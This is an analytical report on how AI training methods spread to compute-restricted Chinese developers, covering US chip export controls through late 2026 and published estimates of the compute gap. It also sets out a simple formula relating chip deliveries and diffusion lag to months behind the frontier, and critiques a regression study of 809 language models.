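# How AI training techniques spread to compute-restricted developers, and what this does to estimates of the compute gap

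## Compute, algorithms and the developers short of chips

Companies that build large AI models depend mainly on a great deal of computing power and good methods for turning it into a capable model. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, which leaves Chinese developers with less computing power. How far they trail in methods depends on how quickly those methods spread from the leading laboratories, nearly all of them American, to everyone else. Methods spread through published papers, engineers who change employers, theft, and open weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model, which its developer puts online for anyone to download, run and study). A large enough shipment of chips would remove most of a trailing developer's deficit if methods spread quickly, but the developer would still be behind if they spread slowly.

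### Operations and methods

Training a language model means showing it text, comparing its prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and adjusting its parameters slightly to improve its predictions. Training compute is the total arithmetic needed to do this over trillions of words, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications). In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Its guess for OpenAI's o1, which R1 rivalled, is ten times as much, though it calls this guess speculative. The compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

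The final training run is only part of what developers spend on compute. They also pay for compute to answer users and to run experiments that test which methods work. According to Epoch AI, most of the money goes to experiments.

An algorithmic improvement is any change that achieves the same capability with fewer operations, or more capability with the same number. Some improvements change the model's architecture, or layout. As a language model writes, it stores a record of all the text so far, and with long texts this record fills the chip's memory. DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the record, so one chip can handle longer texts or more users at once. Other improvements change the training method. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward for good answers. A common older approach also trained a second network to predict how well the model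 would do. DeepSeek's GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has the model write several answers to the same problem and scores each against the group's average, which removes the need for the second network and the computation it required.

Better training data may also save compute. Olmo 3, an open model, outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens (the word fragments into which developers cut text). Its training included distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model, so the gain came partly from that model's abilities and not only from the quality of the text.

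Researchers combine compute and algorithms in a single quantity called effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a fixed baseline. A laboratory that runs 10²⁵ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as the baseline has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This calculation uses one efficiency figure for every scale, but some efficiency gains grow with the amount of compute used. Epoch AI points out that the Transformer, the architecture under nearly all current language models, saves more in larger training runs. A small laboratory that copies such a technique therefore gains less from it than the large laboratory it copied.

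### Knowing a technique and having the chips for it

The diffusion lag is the time between a leading laboratory using a technique and a trailing developer using it successfully. The capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and the trailing developer's model matching it. The two lags would be equal if knowing a technique were enough to benefit from it.

A company that learns a rival's methods on the day the rival releases its model still has to do its own training run, which Epoch AI assumes takes about three months, and the leaders keep advancing in the meantime. A run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take two and a half years on 10,000 of the same chips. No company would wait that long, so in practice a company with fewer chips trains a smaller, less capable model. Training can also slow down at a company whose engineers know as much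 as they did before. Late in 2026, as US rules tightened, Tencent's president told analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down, the Hindustan Times reported.

Copying a technique also takes experiments, since a paper or a rumour rarely gives all the details. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese start-ups, use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that they still have to do substantial research even when they borrow knowledge from others.

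Distillation can also make the capability lag the shorter of the two. DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on the outputs of R1, without putting it through R1's reinforcement learning. The Qwen model scored 94.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, where R1 scored 97.3%, and 62.1% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where R1 scored 71.5%. A developer that distils a rival's model can likewise come close to its scores without learning how the rival trained it, so a short capability lag is weak evidence that techniques have spread.

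### Who the restricted developers are

US rules restrict developers based on where they are headquartered, and the restricted developers near the frontier are Chinese. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are conglomerates with large incomes from other businesses. According to the Hindustan Times, they have big stockpiles of Nvidia chips and get priority access to the best chips that Chinese factories can make. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu (now Z.ai) lack these advantages. They run at a loss and must keep releasing new models to raise money for the next ones.

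Export controls and a lack of money both limit how many chips Chinese developers can buy. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Lifting the controls would therefore end only part of the shortage.

### The controls, from 2022 to November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, issued its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. Nvidia, the dominant maker of these chips, sold China modified versions that stayed under the limits. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rules. From 17 November 2023, the licence requirement also covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore needed a licence too. The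 industry later became unsure whether this requirement still applied, so BIS confirmed in May 2026 that it did, according to Mondaq's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added further controls on computing items and chipmaking equipment in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide scheme that sorted countries into three tiers (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls*, 2026). The Trump administration declined to enforce it.

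In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20, the weakened chip Nvidia was then selling to China. In July Nvidia announced that it would get the licences. In December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip though a generation behind Nvidia's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The conditions printed in the Federal Register (2026) limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the volume shipped to US customers, and require an independent laboratory to check every shipment.

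China itself then in effect blocked imports of the H200 to push its companies towards domestic chips. Large numbers of H200s are reportedly in Hong Kong, and the authorities could let them into the mainland gradually.

Throughout this period, the law covered the sale of chips but not their rental. A Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but it could rent them in a Malaysian data centre and train on them from China. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to restrict such rentals. The bill would redefine "exports" to include remote access (Carnegie Endowment, 2026), but the Senate had not passed it by May.

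BIS acted by regulation instead, with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Its mid-November release presented the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through third countries (BIS, 2026). Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 Nvidia H100s, a very small cluster by current standards. The rule can also apply to chips already installed, and existing providers have ninety days to get a licence, though BIS has published no criteria for granting one. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, notes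 that the rule as written does not cover data centres inside the United States or computing used only for commercial recommendation systems. The recommendation exemption could also cover a good deal of other work if officials read it loosely.

### Where the chips come from

Chinese developers use legally imported, domestic, smuggled and rented chips. Legal imports dominated in 2024. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports that roughly one million Nvidia chips were legally delivered that year, most of them weakened versions, compared with 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B. Less than half of the chips made by SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, worked, compared with about 90% at TSMC in Taiwan. Developers also complained of crashes and poor documentation in Huawei's software. More than 90% of 130 Chinese language models released from 2017 to 2024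 were trained on Western hardware.

The balance has since shifted towards domestic chips. The bank UBS estimates that domestic makers supplied 40% of China's AI processors in 2025. Alibaba says it is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei chips for its next flagship model, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*.

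Smuggling is harder to measure. The think tank CNAS (2025) extrapolated from known cases to a median estimate of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Customs records provide further evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, interprets this discrepancy as a sign of smuggling. That is plausible but unproven, because mismatched trade figures can have innocent causes.

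The most widely cited breakdown of China's AI compute for 2026 comes from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that wants tighter controls. It estimates that remote access supplies nearly a quarter of that compute and smuggled chips another fifth. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports that the institute put the 2026 total at the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s and, before the November rule, expected it to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

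Other counts differ widely. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated that China had about 2.8 million H100-equivalents and rented more than a third of its compute remotely. By November, a new ChinaTalk model put the rented share at a fifth. But because rented chips sit in large clusters, the model estimated that they make up about a third of the compute that Chinese laboratories can use for frontier training, or some 1.2 million H100-equivalents.

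### How large the gap is

Published estimates of the compute ratio, the leader's compute divided by the trailing developer's, range from about three to about fifty. The lowest is a projection in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, and the highest is from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress give figures in between, as does *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The estimates differ mostly because the sources counted different things.

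| Source | What it compares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | National stock: number of AI chips, US and China, projected for end-2025 | about 3 |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | National stock: performance of known AI supercomputers, 2025 | about 5 |
| Epoch AI | One training run: o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | about 10 (speculative) |
| Epoch AI | Yearly budget: Anthropic's compute spending and that of MiniMax and Zhipu combined, 2025 | over 10 |
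| Anthropic | National access to compute, if the US tightens its controls | about 11 |
| 80,000 Hours | National AI computing power, 2026 | about 16 |
| Institute for Progress | Compute produced in 2026, with no exports to China and no smuggling | 21–49 |
| Council on Foreign Relations | Yearly output: Nvidia and Huawei | 20 (2025), 25 (2026), 50 (2027) |

The spending comparison comes closest to describing a single laboratory's situation. It compares Anthropic with two companies combined, so Anthropic's spending must be more than twenty times that of the company that spends less. It leaves out ByteDance and Alibaba, which have far more to spend.

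Anthropic's elevenfold figure needs more caution. The company credits it to "one study", without giving the assumptions or saying whether the figure refers to a stock of chips or a year's additions. Anthropic also competes with Chinese laboratories and is arguing for the tighter controls on which the figure is based. The sixteenfold ratio, which ServerNews traces to the Institute for Progress and describes as an advantage in training compute, refers to 2026 with renting and smuggling continuing at full scale. Tighter controls should produce a gap wider than sixteenfold, not narrower, so the two figures are very unlikely to measure the same thing.

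The Council on Foreign Relations made assumptions about Huawei's output that favour the company: 800,000 chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's still falls from 5% to 4% to 2%, because Nvidia improves its chips and increases production faster. This ratio compares only the two companies' production, so it excludes the imported, smuggled and rented chips that Chinese developers train on and, on the US side, the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. It greatly overstates today's gap between laboratories, but it indicates where the gap would head if Chinese developers lost every foreign source of chips.

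The threefold figure from CSIS errs in the other direction because it counts weak and strong chips alike, though it also omits smuggled and rented chips, which would narrow the gap. Its author, Barath Harithas, doubts that national totals matter much. In his view, China needs enough chips in one place for one laboratory to match an American training run, and he judged that it could already assemble the roughly 100,000 that the largest runs then used. He expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030, and thinks a patchwork of sources will no longer supply enough.

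Estimates of what the H200 sales would add have the same problem with baselines. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that 890,000 of the chips, by its estimate the most the January rule allows, would raise China's processing power more than 250% above its projected 2026 level. But an H200 has more and faster memory than an H100 while doing about as much arithmetic per second, so 890,000 would add only about a fifth to the 4.6 million H100-equivalents that the Institute for Progress counts. The 250% must refer to a much smaller base, closer to one year of Chinese production than to everything that Chinese companies own, smuggle and rent.

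Even if the number of chips to be delivered were agreed, how much of the present deficit they would close would still depend on how efficiently their new owners train. A laboratory that already trains as efficiently as the leaders would see its deficit shrink in step with the delivery, but one that gets half as much from each operation would still be a factor of two behind when it had as many chips as they do.

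## The arithmetic of a technique lag and a chip supply

A short formula combines a trailing developer's two disadvantages, fewer chips and older methods, and shows what a delivery of chips would change. On the simplest assumptions, the developer ends up closer to the leader after the delivery if techniques spread faster, but the chips shorten its lag by the same number of months either way.

### The gap as a product

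Suppose a leading laboratory trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and a trailing laboratory can use only 10²⁵. The compute ratio for one training run, R, is 10. Suppose also that the leader's algorithmic efficiency triples every year and that the trailing laboratory uses the methods the leader used a year ago. The trailing laboratory's 10²⁵ FLOP are then equivalent to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the leader's current methods, so the leader has thirty times as much effective compute.

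More generally, let g be the factor by which the leader's algorithmic efficiency grows in a year, and L the diffusion lag in years. Methods that are L years old are g^L times less efficient than current ones, so:

gap in effective compute = R × g^L

The tripling is an assumption. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) uses the same figure, but *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year.

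It is not obvious how much of a thirtyfold gap to blame on compute. Matching the leader's compute would cut the gap from 30 to 3, and matching its methods would cut it from 30 to 10. Those reductions, 27 and 20, add up to more than the whole gap. Logarithms get round this because they turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the gap is ln R + L ln g, and compute's share of it is:

ln R / (ln R + L ln g)

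Logarithms also suit the way models improve. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points to an index of many benchmarks that rises by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in compute.

With R = 10 and g = 3, compute accounts for the whole gap if there is no diffusion lag, about 81% with a six-month lag, 68% with a one-year lag and 51% with a two-year lag.

### Adding the chips

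Now suppose the trailing laboratory receives enough chips to make its training runs five times larger but keeps its existing methods. R falls from 10 to 2. The remaining gap is 2 with no diffusion lag, about 3.5 with a six-month lag, 6 with a one-year lag and 18 with a two-year lag.

Converting these ratios into time requires the leader's growth rate. Training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's trends page (2026). With the assumed threefold annual gain in efficiency, the leader's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. A developer with one-fifteenth of the leader's effective compute is therefore a year behind. For any other gap, the lag in months is 12 × ln(gap) / ln 15.

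| Diffusion lag | Gap before | Gap after | Months behind before | Months behind after | Months made up | Share of gap closed (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 10.2 | 3.1 | about 7 | 70% |
| 6 months | 17.3 | 3.5 | 12.6 | 5.5 | about 7 | 56% |
| 1 year | 30 | 6 | 15.1 | 7.9 | about 7 | 47% |
| 2 years | 90 | 18 | 19.9 | 12.8 | about 7 | 36% |

A laboratory with two-year-old methods starts out only 20 months behind because its training runs are larger than the leader's were when those methods were new. Two years ago the leader's runs were 25 times smaller than they are now, while the trailing laboratory's runs are only ten times smaller than the leader's current ones.

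In every row, the chips reduce the time behind the leader by about seven months, regardless of the diffusion lag. A fivefold increase in compute divides the gap by five whatever its original size, and a leader growing fifteenfold a year takes about seven months to grow fivefold.

In this model, fast diffusion doesn't increase the number of months that the chips take off the gap, so the claim that chips close the gap "more completely" when techniques spread quickly is easy to misread. The claim is true of the gap that remains. A developer with no diffusion lag ends up three months behind, and one with a two-year lag ends up almost thirteen months behind. It is also true of the share of the gap that the chips close, which is 70% with no lag and 36% with a two-year lag, but the share is larger with no lag only because the gap was smaller to begin with.

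For a government that wants to know how much a chip sale would speed up a rival, the relevant figure is the seven months, which stays the same however well its own laboratories keep their secrets. The remainder matters more if the government worries about the rival coming within, say, half a year of the frontier. The same delivery would bring a developer with a six-month diffusion lag that close, but not one with a one-year lag.

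With g = 3, the formula implies that shortening the diffusion lag by about eighteen months is worth as much as a fivefold increase in compute. Shortening it from a year to six months is worth only a 1.7-fold increase, or about two and a half months.

The seven-month figure depends on the assumed growth rates. Fogelson and colleagues use slightly lower rates in their projections, 2.8 times a year for algorithms and 4.1 times a year for training compute, which would raise the figure to about eight months. If efficiency grew sixtyfold a year, the top of the published range, the figure would fall to about three and a half months. The calculation also assumes that the trailing developer's compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's after the delivery. If the trailing developer's compute did not grow, the leader's fivefold annual growth would restore the old ratio within a year.

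### When both sides get the same technique

Better algorithms help developers who are short of chips by letting them do more with each chip, but they help the leader as well.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of rising compute efficiency. It defines efficiency in terms of money, so the measure includes cheaper hardware as well as better algorithms. The access effect is that training a model to a given performance costs less over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget can achieve more over time.

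Pilz and colleagues illustrate the effects with a large investor, a medium-sized company and an individual, whose budgets stay fixed while efficiency improves. At first none of them can train a model with a particular capability. The large investor becomes able to first, then the company, and eventually the individual. By then the large investor has moved on to capabilities that the others can't reach, so the three stay in the same order.

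The example assumes that everyone gets each improvement at the same time, so the diffusion lag is zero. The formula gives the same result, because when L is zero the gap stays at R however fast algorithms improve. Pilz and colleagues allow one main exception, where better performance stops being useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, after which a leader had little left to gain and everyone else could catch up.

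Epoch AI argued in April 2026 that a source of efficiency helps developers with little compute to compete only if it helps them much more than it helps developers with a lot. Otherwise, in its words, "a ten-fold compute gap stays a ten-fold compute gap". It applied this condition to three things that a developer short of compute might do: invent better methods, copy the leader's methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's models.

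Epoch AI thought invention was more likely to favour the leaders. A laboratory with more compute can test more ideas, and it can copy whatever its smaller rivals publish. An invention released with open weights gives its inventor an advantage only until the leaders adopt it. However, a shortage of chips may push researchers towards risky ideas that save a lot of compute, while a laboratory with enormous training runs loses more if an idea fails.

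Copying helps the trailing developer more than the leader, because the leader already has the technique. In the formula, copying reduces g^L, but g^L can't fall below 1, so copying alone can't bring the gap below R.

Distillation can narrow the gap further, because a strong model's outputs carry some of what it learned from the leader's compute. Epoch AI guesses, on what it calls patchy evidence, that distillation reduces the compute needed by a factor of several, but probably not ten. If the factor were three, the gap for a laboratory with a six-month diffusion lag would fall from 17.3 to 5.8, well below the compute ratio. But distillation works less well as the student model gets smaller, and leaders can keep their strongest models to themselves. It also mainly helps laboratories catch up rather than overtake, because it depends on the leader having trained a better model first.

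### Data, engineering and scale

The formula treats everything other than compute as a technique that arrives after a delay. Private data doesn't fit that description, because a laboratory can't get a rival's data by reading about it, as it can a training method. Pilz and colleagues assume in their basic model that everyone has enough data, and add that the advantage could shift considerably if one developer held much of the best data. Suppose the leader's private data were worth a factor of two in compute. After the fivefold delivery, a trailing developer that knew every technique would then be a factor of four behind, or about six months, instead of a factor of two, or about three months.

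Engineering skill is also slow to copy, and it determines how much usable compute a delivery of chips provides. Training one model on many thousands of chips requires engineers to divide the work so that chips don't sit idle waiting for each other. For this reason, Pilz and colleagues warn that access to a lot of compute does not guarantee a powerful model. A forum post, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, adds that this work is easy to overlook. A company that uses the same percentage of its chips' theoretical speed as last year seems to have made no algorithmic progress, but its engineers may have had to work hard to keep that percentage steady on a much larger cluster. If the percentage halved at a trailing laboratory when its cluster grew fivefold, its usable compute would rise only two and a half times, and the delivery would make up about four months of the lag instead of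 seven.

A single g also can't describe techniques that save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch AI concedes the same limitation in *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI might affect the economy.

When a technique's benefit grows with scale, the speed of diffusion changes how far new chips reduce the trailing laboratory's lag. Suppose a technique doubles efficiency at the laboratory's present scale and triples it in runs five times larger. If the laboratory already knows the technique, a fivefold increase in chips raises its effective compute 7.5 times and makes up about nine months. If it doesn't, the same increase makes up the usual seven months. The more that recent progress consists of such techniques, the stronger the case that diffusion makes chips more valuable.

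### Chips that shorten the lag

The formula also assumes that more chips don't change the diffusion lag. But copying a technique takes experiments, so a lab whose experiments were delayed by a lack of compute might copy its rivals faster once it had more.

Barnett listed 36 innovations that went into Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, open models from Meta and DeepSeek, and estimated the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. About half would have been possible on no more than eight H100s. A quarter used almost no training compute, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states. If he is right, chips would do little to shorten the lag.

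That conclusion is too strong for the most recent techniques. Barnett counted only experiments that the papers reported, which leaves out failed attempts and much of the later work of checking that ideas hold in large models. He also had no information on methods that closed laboratories keep secret, which are the hardest for a trailing developer to copy. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, a typical innovation would need around 1,000 H100s by 2028. That is still few for a large Chinese company, but laboratories test many ideas for each one they keep.

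Suppose a fivefold chip delivery also halved a one-year diffusion lag. The gap would fall from 30 to about 3.5, and the delivery would make up nine and a half months instead of seven. A laboratory with no diffusion lag to shorten would make up only seven months. In this case, developers who are slow to learn from others gain the most time from chips, which is the reverse of what happens with techniques that work better at scale.

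### A follower that learns more when it is further behind

Techniques don't all arrive after the same delay. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a paper on international agreements to pause AI development, models diffusion as depending on the size of the gap between follower and leader. The follower's progress each month is the sum of its own research, which grows with its compute, and diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap. As the follower catches up, it gains less from diffusion, until most of its progress has to come from its own research.

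Gan also distinguishes between measures that people often call by the same word, "lead". The capability gap is the distance between the two developers on a scale of capability. The calendar lag is the same as the capability lag, which the table above gives in months. Catch-up time is how long the leader could stop work and still be ahead.

Catch-up time is normally longer than the calendar lag, because diffusion weakens as the follower approaches a leader that has stopped. Gan uses the two numbers to calculate how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If the follower is six months behind but would need twelve months to catch up with a leader standing still, and research speeds are constant, diffusion must supply about 80% of its progress at the start. With the same catch-up time, the share is 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month lag. Gan takes the lags and the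 catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents the figures as illustrations, not measurements.

In this model, a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of twelve. Its calendar lag would be the same on the day the chips were installed, because it would not yet have trained anything on them.

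The chips save less time when diffusion is faster. Gan assumes that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so five times the compute makes the follower's own research about 2.2 times as fast. With constant research speeds, this would cut the catch-up time from twelve months to about 7.6. If diffusion were twice as fast, the catch-up time would be about 8.2 months without the chips and 5.7 with them. The follower would be closer to the leader, but the chips would save about two and a half months instead of more than four, because diffusion would already account for more of the follower's progress.

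Part of this result comes from how Gan defines diffusion. In his model, diffusion raises the follower's capability directly, without requiring extra compute. This describes downloading a rival's open weights fairly well and distillation roughly, but not learning a training method, which is of little use to a laboratory without the chips to apply it. The fixed-lag formula fits methods better because it multiplies the follower's efficiency by its compute.

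### Techniques that never spread

Some techniques may never reach the trailing developer, although a fixed diffusion lag implies that all of them eventually do. OpenAI published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of these details for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that new methods now spread mainly when employees change companies. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) find that a meaningful part of measured efficiency gains is proprietary, and infer that diffusion may be slower than many people assume.

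If leaders kept some techniques secret permanently, the gap would grow every year. Suppose that half of each year's threefold gain, measured on a log scale, never reached the trailing developer. Its disadvantage in techniques would grow by a factor of about 1.7 a year, and within three years this would cancel the benefit of a fivefold increase in its chip supply.

Fogelson and colleagues are less concerned about such secrets. They compare a frontier developer that triples its training spending each year with a developer whose budget never grows. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms, so the fixed-budget developer still improves, at about 55% of the frontier developer's pace. If they start level, the fixed-budget developer after nine years is roughly where the frontier developer was after five.

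Whether a compute-restricted developer ever catches up with an unrestricted one depends on the measure. On any measure with a maximum, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly, the gap eventually closes because both developers approach the same limit. A cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, for example, so a more powerful computer offers no advantage to someone who only wants to beat humans at chess. The gap need not close on a measure without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that chip controls can keep a rival behind permanently on such measures but only delay it on those with a maximum.

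Their main calculation assumes that all algorithmic progress is shared. They acknowledge that leading companies may keep some of it private, which could slow the fixed-budget developer substantially, but argue that the long-run result still holds as long as shared progress does not stop altogether. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't show how long the long run is. If half of the algorithmic gains stayed private, the fixed-budget developer's pace would fall from 55% of the frontier developer's to about 34%. The fixed-budget developer would then need nine years to get where the frontier developer got in three. Chinese laboratories increase their budgets, so they should do better than this, but secrecy would slow them in the same way.

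## What statistical studies of released models show

The gap formula uses g, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and L, the diffusion lag. No laboratory publishes either number, so researchers try to estimate them by comparing the scores of released models with the compute used to train them. If this year's models beat last year's at the same compute, methods or data have improved. If one company's models regularly beat others of the same compute and date, that company has some advantage its rivals have not copied. This approach has produced widely differing estimates of g and only weak evidence about L.

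### A regression on 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, by Mertens and colleagues at MIT, uses 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most come from a leaderboard for open models on the website Hugging Face. The measure of performance is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. To estimate compute, the researchers multiply a model's parameters by its training tokens and then by six, a standard approximation. They fit one equation to all the models:

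log-odds of the score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, so a score of 50% has log-odds of zero. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which raises a score of 50% to 69%. The study has three periods of nine months to a year each. The period effect is what models released in the same period have in common, whoever made them. The developer effect is what one company's models have in common across all three periods, compared with the models of small developers. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

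Each effect converts into a compute multiplier, the factor by which compute would have had to increase to raise the score by the same amount. For an effect e, the multiplier is 10^(e/0.79). Models from the last period have an effect of 0.69 relative to the first, so shared progress raised scores as much as using 7.5 times the compute would have. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year.

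That figure is less reliable than it looks. All of the gain appears between the first and second periods, and none between the second and third. The figure also depends on which models the regression includes. The same conversion gives a 2.2-fold gain when the regression includes only models from the ten major developers, and a 51-fold gain when it includes only the larger half of those models.

The developer effects vary even more. The table's figures for DeepSeek and Microsoft are published, and the rest are calculated from the published coefficients.

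| Developer | Compute multiplier, against small developers | Statistically significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | no |
| Meta | 4.8 | no |
| Google | 6.2 | yes |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7.0 | yes |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | no |
| OpenAI | 10.5 | no |
| xAI | 13 | no |
| 01.AI | 23 | yes |
| Microsoft | 60 | yes |
| Nvidia | 61 | yes |

Models from the same company also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After adjusting for release date and developer, a major developer's model at the 90th percentile of efficiency is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

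At the frontier, compute outweighs everything else. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Training compute grew almost 5,000-fold between the two models, which adds 2.9 in the equation, more than the whole rise. Shared progress added 0.7 and OpenAI's advantage over Meta added 0.3. The remainder subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 scored lower for its compute than OpenAI's other models did. By this accounting, compute explains 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which Mertens and colleagues summarise as 80–90%.

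### What the effects reveal about diffusion

The period effect captures techniques that every developer adopts within a few months, since these improve all later models, and the developer effect captures techniques that one company keeps to itself throughout. But many techniques stay within one company for a year and then spread, and the regression divides their benefit between the two effects and the remainder. The regression also estimates a single developer effect for each company over the whole two and a half years, so the results can't show whether a company's advantage was shrinking. For both reasons, the study can't be used to estimate a diffusion lag.

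The multipliers are weak evidence that techniques did not reach China slowly. If techniques had spread slowly, Chinese developers should have lower multipliers than American ones, but Alibaba and 01.AI, a Beijing start-up, have higher multipliers than Meta and Google. DeepSeek has the lowest multiplier of the ten, probably because its compute was overestimated. Mertens and colleagues estimate DeepSeek-V3's training compute at 10^25.8 FLOP, about sixteen times Epoch AI's estimate for R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Counting all of them would produce an error of about this size and make DeepSeek look much less efficient than it is.

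Good data, distillation and tuning to the test all raise a developer effect just as a better algorithm would, so the effect doesn't isolate the value of a company's secret algorithms. Microsoft and Nvidia top the table, though neither led the frontier in these years. Microsoft trained its Phi models heavily on synthetic text written by larger models, and the regression doesn't count the compute used for those larger models.

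Estimated efficiency differences between developers also depend on model size. Across the full sample, Microsoft appears 26 times as efficient as DeepSeek, but among the larger half of the major developers' models, it appears only about 1.3 times as efficient. Mertens and colleagues suggest that small models may be easier to optimise because a company can repeat the experiments.

The baseline is also a problem because small developers often fine-tune models that larger companies have released. As a result, about 770 of the leaderboard's models descend from only 211 base models. A small developer's version of Llama inherits Meta's training methods, so Meta's advantage over small developers probably looks smaller than it was. The methods spread in the sense that other developers could use the resulting model, but the small developer may not have learned how to train such a model itself.

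### Whether leadership requires more compute

Mertens and colleagues infer that a company or country is unlikely to stay dominant in AI without better access to compute than its rivals. This is plausible, but the 80–90% figure supports it less than it appears to.

The figure describes how the frontier moved over time, and it is little help in explaining the gap between two laboratories at the same date. Compute accounts for most of the frontier's progress because it grew 5,000-fold while shared efficiency grew 7.5-fold, but the compute of two laboratories may differ only tenfold. By the study's estimates, OpenAI was 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek. With a tenfold compute ratio, compute would then account for about 60% of the gap between them, measured in logarithms. The 60% is only an illustration, because neither company's estimate is statistically significant and DeepSeek's is probably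 too low.

The compute figures for closed models are also guesses. The figure for GPT-4.5 comes from the website LifeArchitect.ai, and Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the site's estimates are highly uncertain. If the GPT-4.5 figure is ten times too high, compute's contribution to the 2.5 points falls from 2.9 to 2.1.

They therefore repeated the analysis without these guesses, which left DeepSeek-V3 as the best model, with 73%. They still found compute to be the largest contributor, but this result relies on the compute figure for V3, which is probably sixteen times too high. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only about five times as much compute for V3 as Meta used for Llama 2. That would explain 0.55 of the 1.8-point rise in log-odds, or 30%. Correcting V3's compute would also change the other coefficients, so the 30% is rough. Even so, DeepSeek, which was short of chips, seems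 to have got most of its improvement over Llama 2 from something other than a larger training run.

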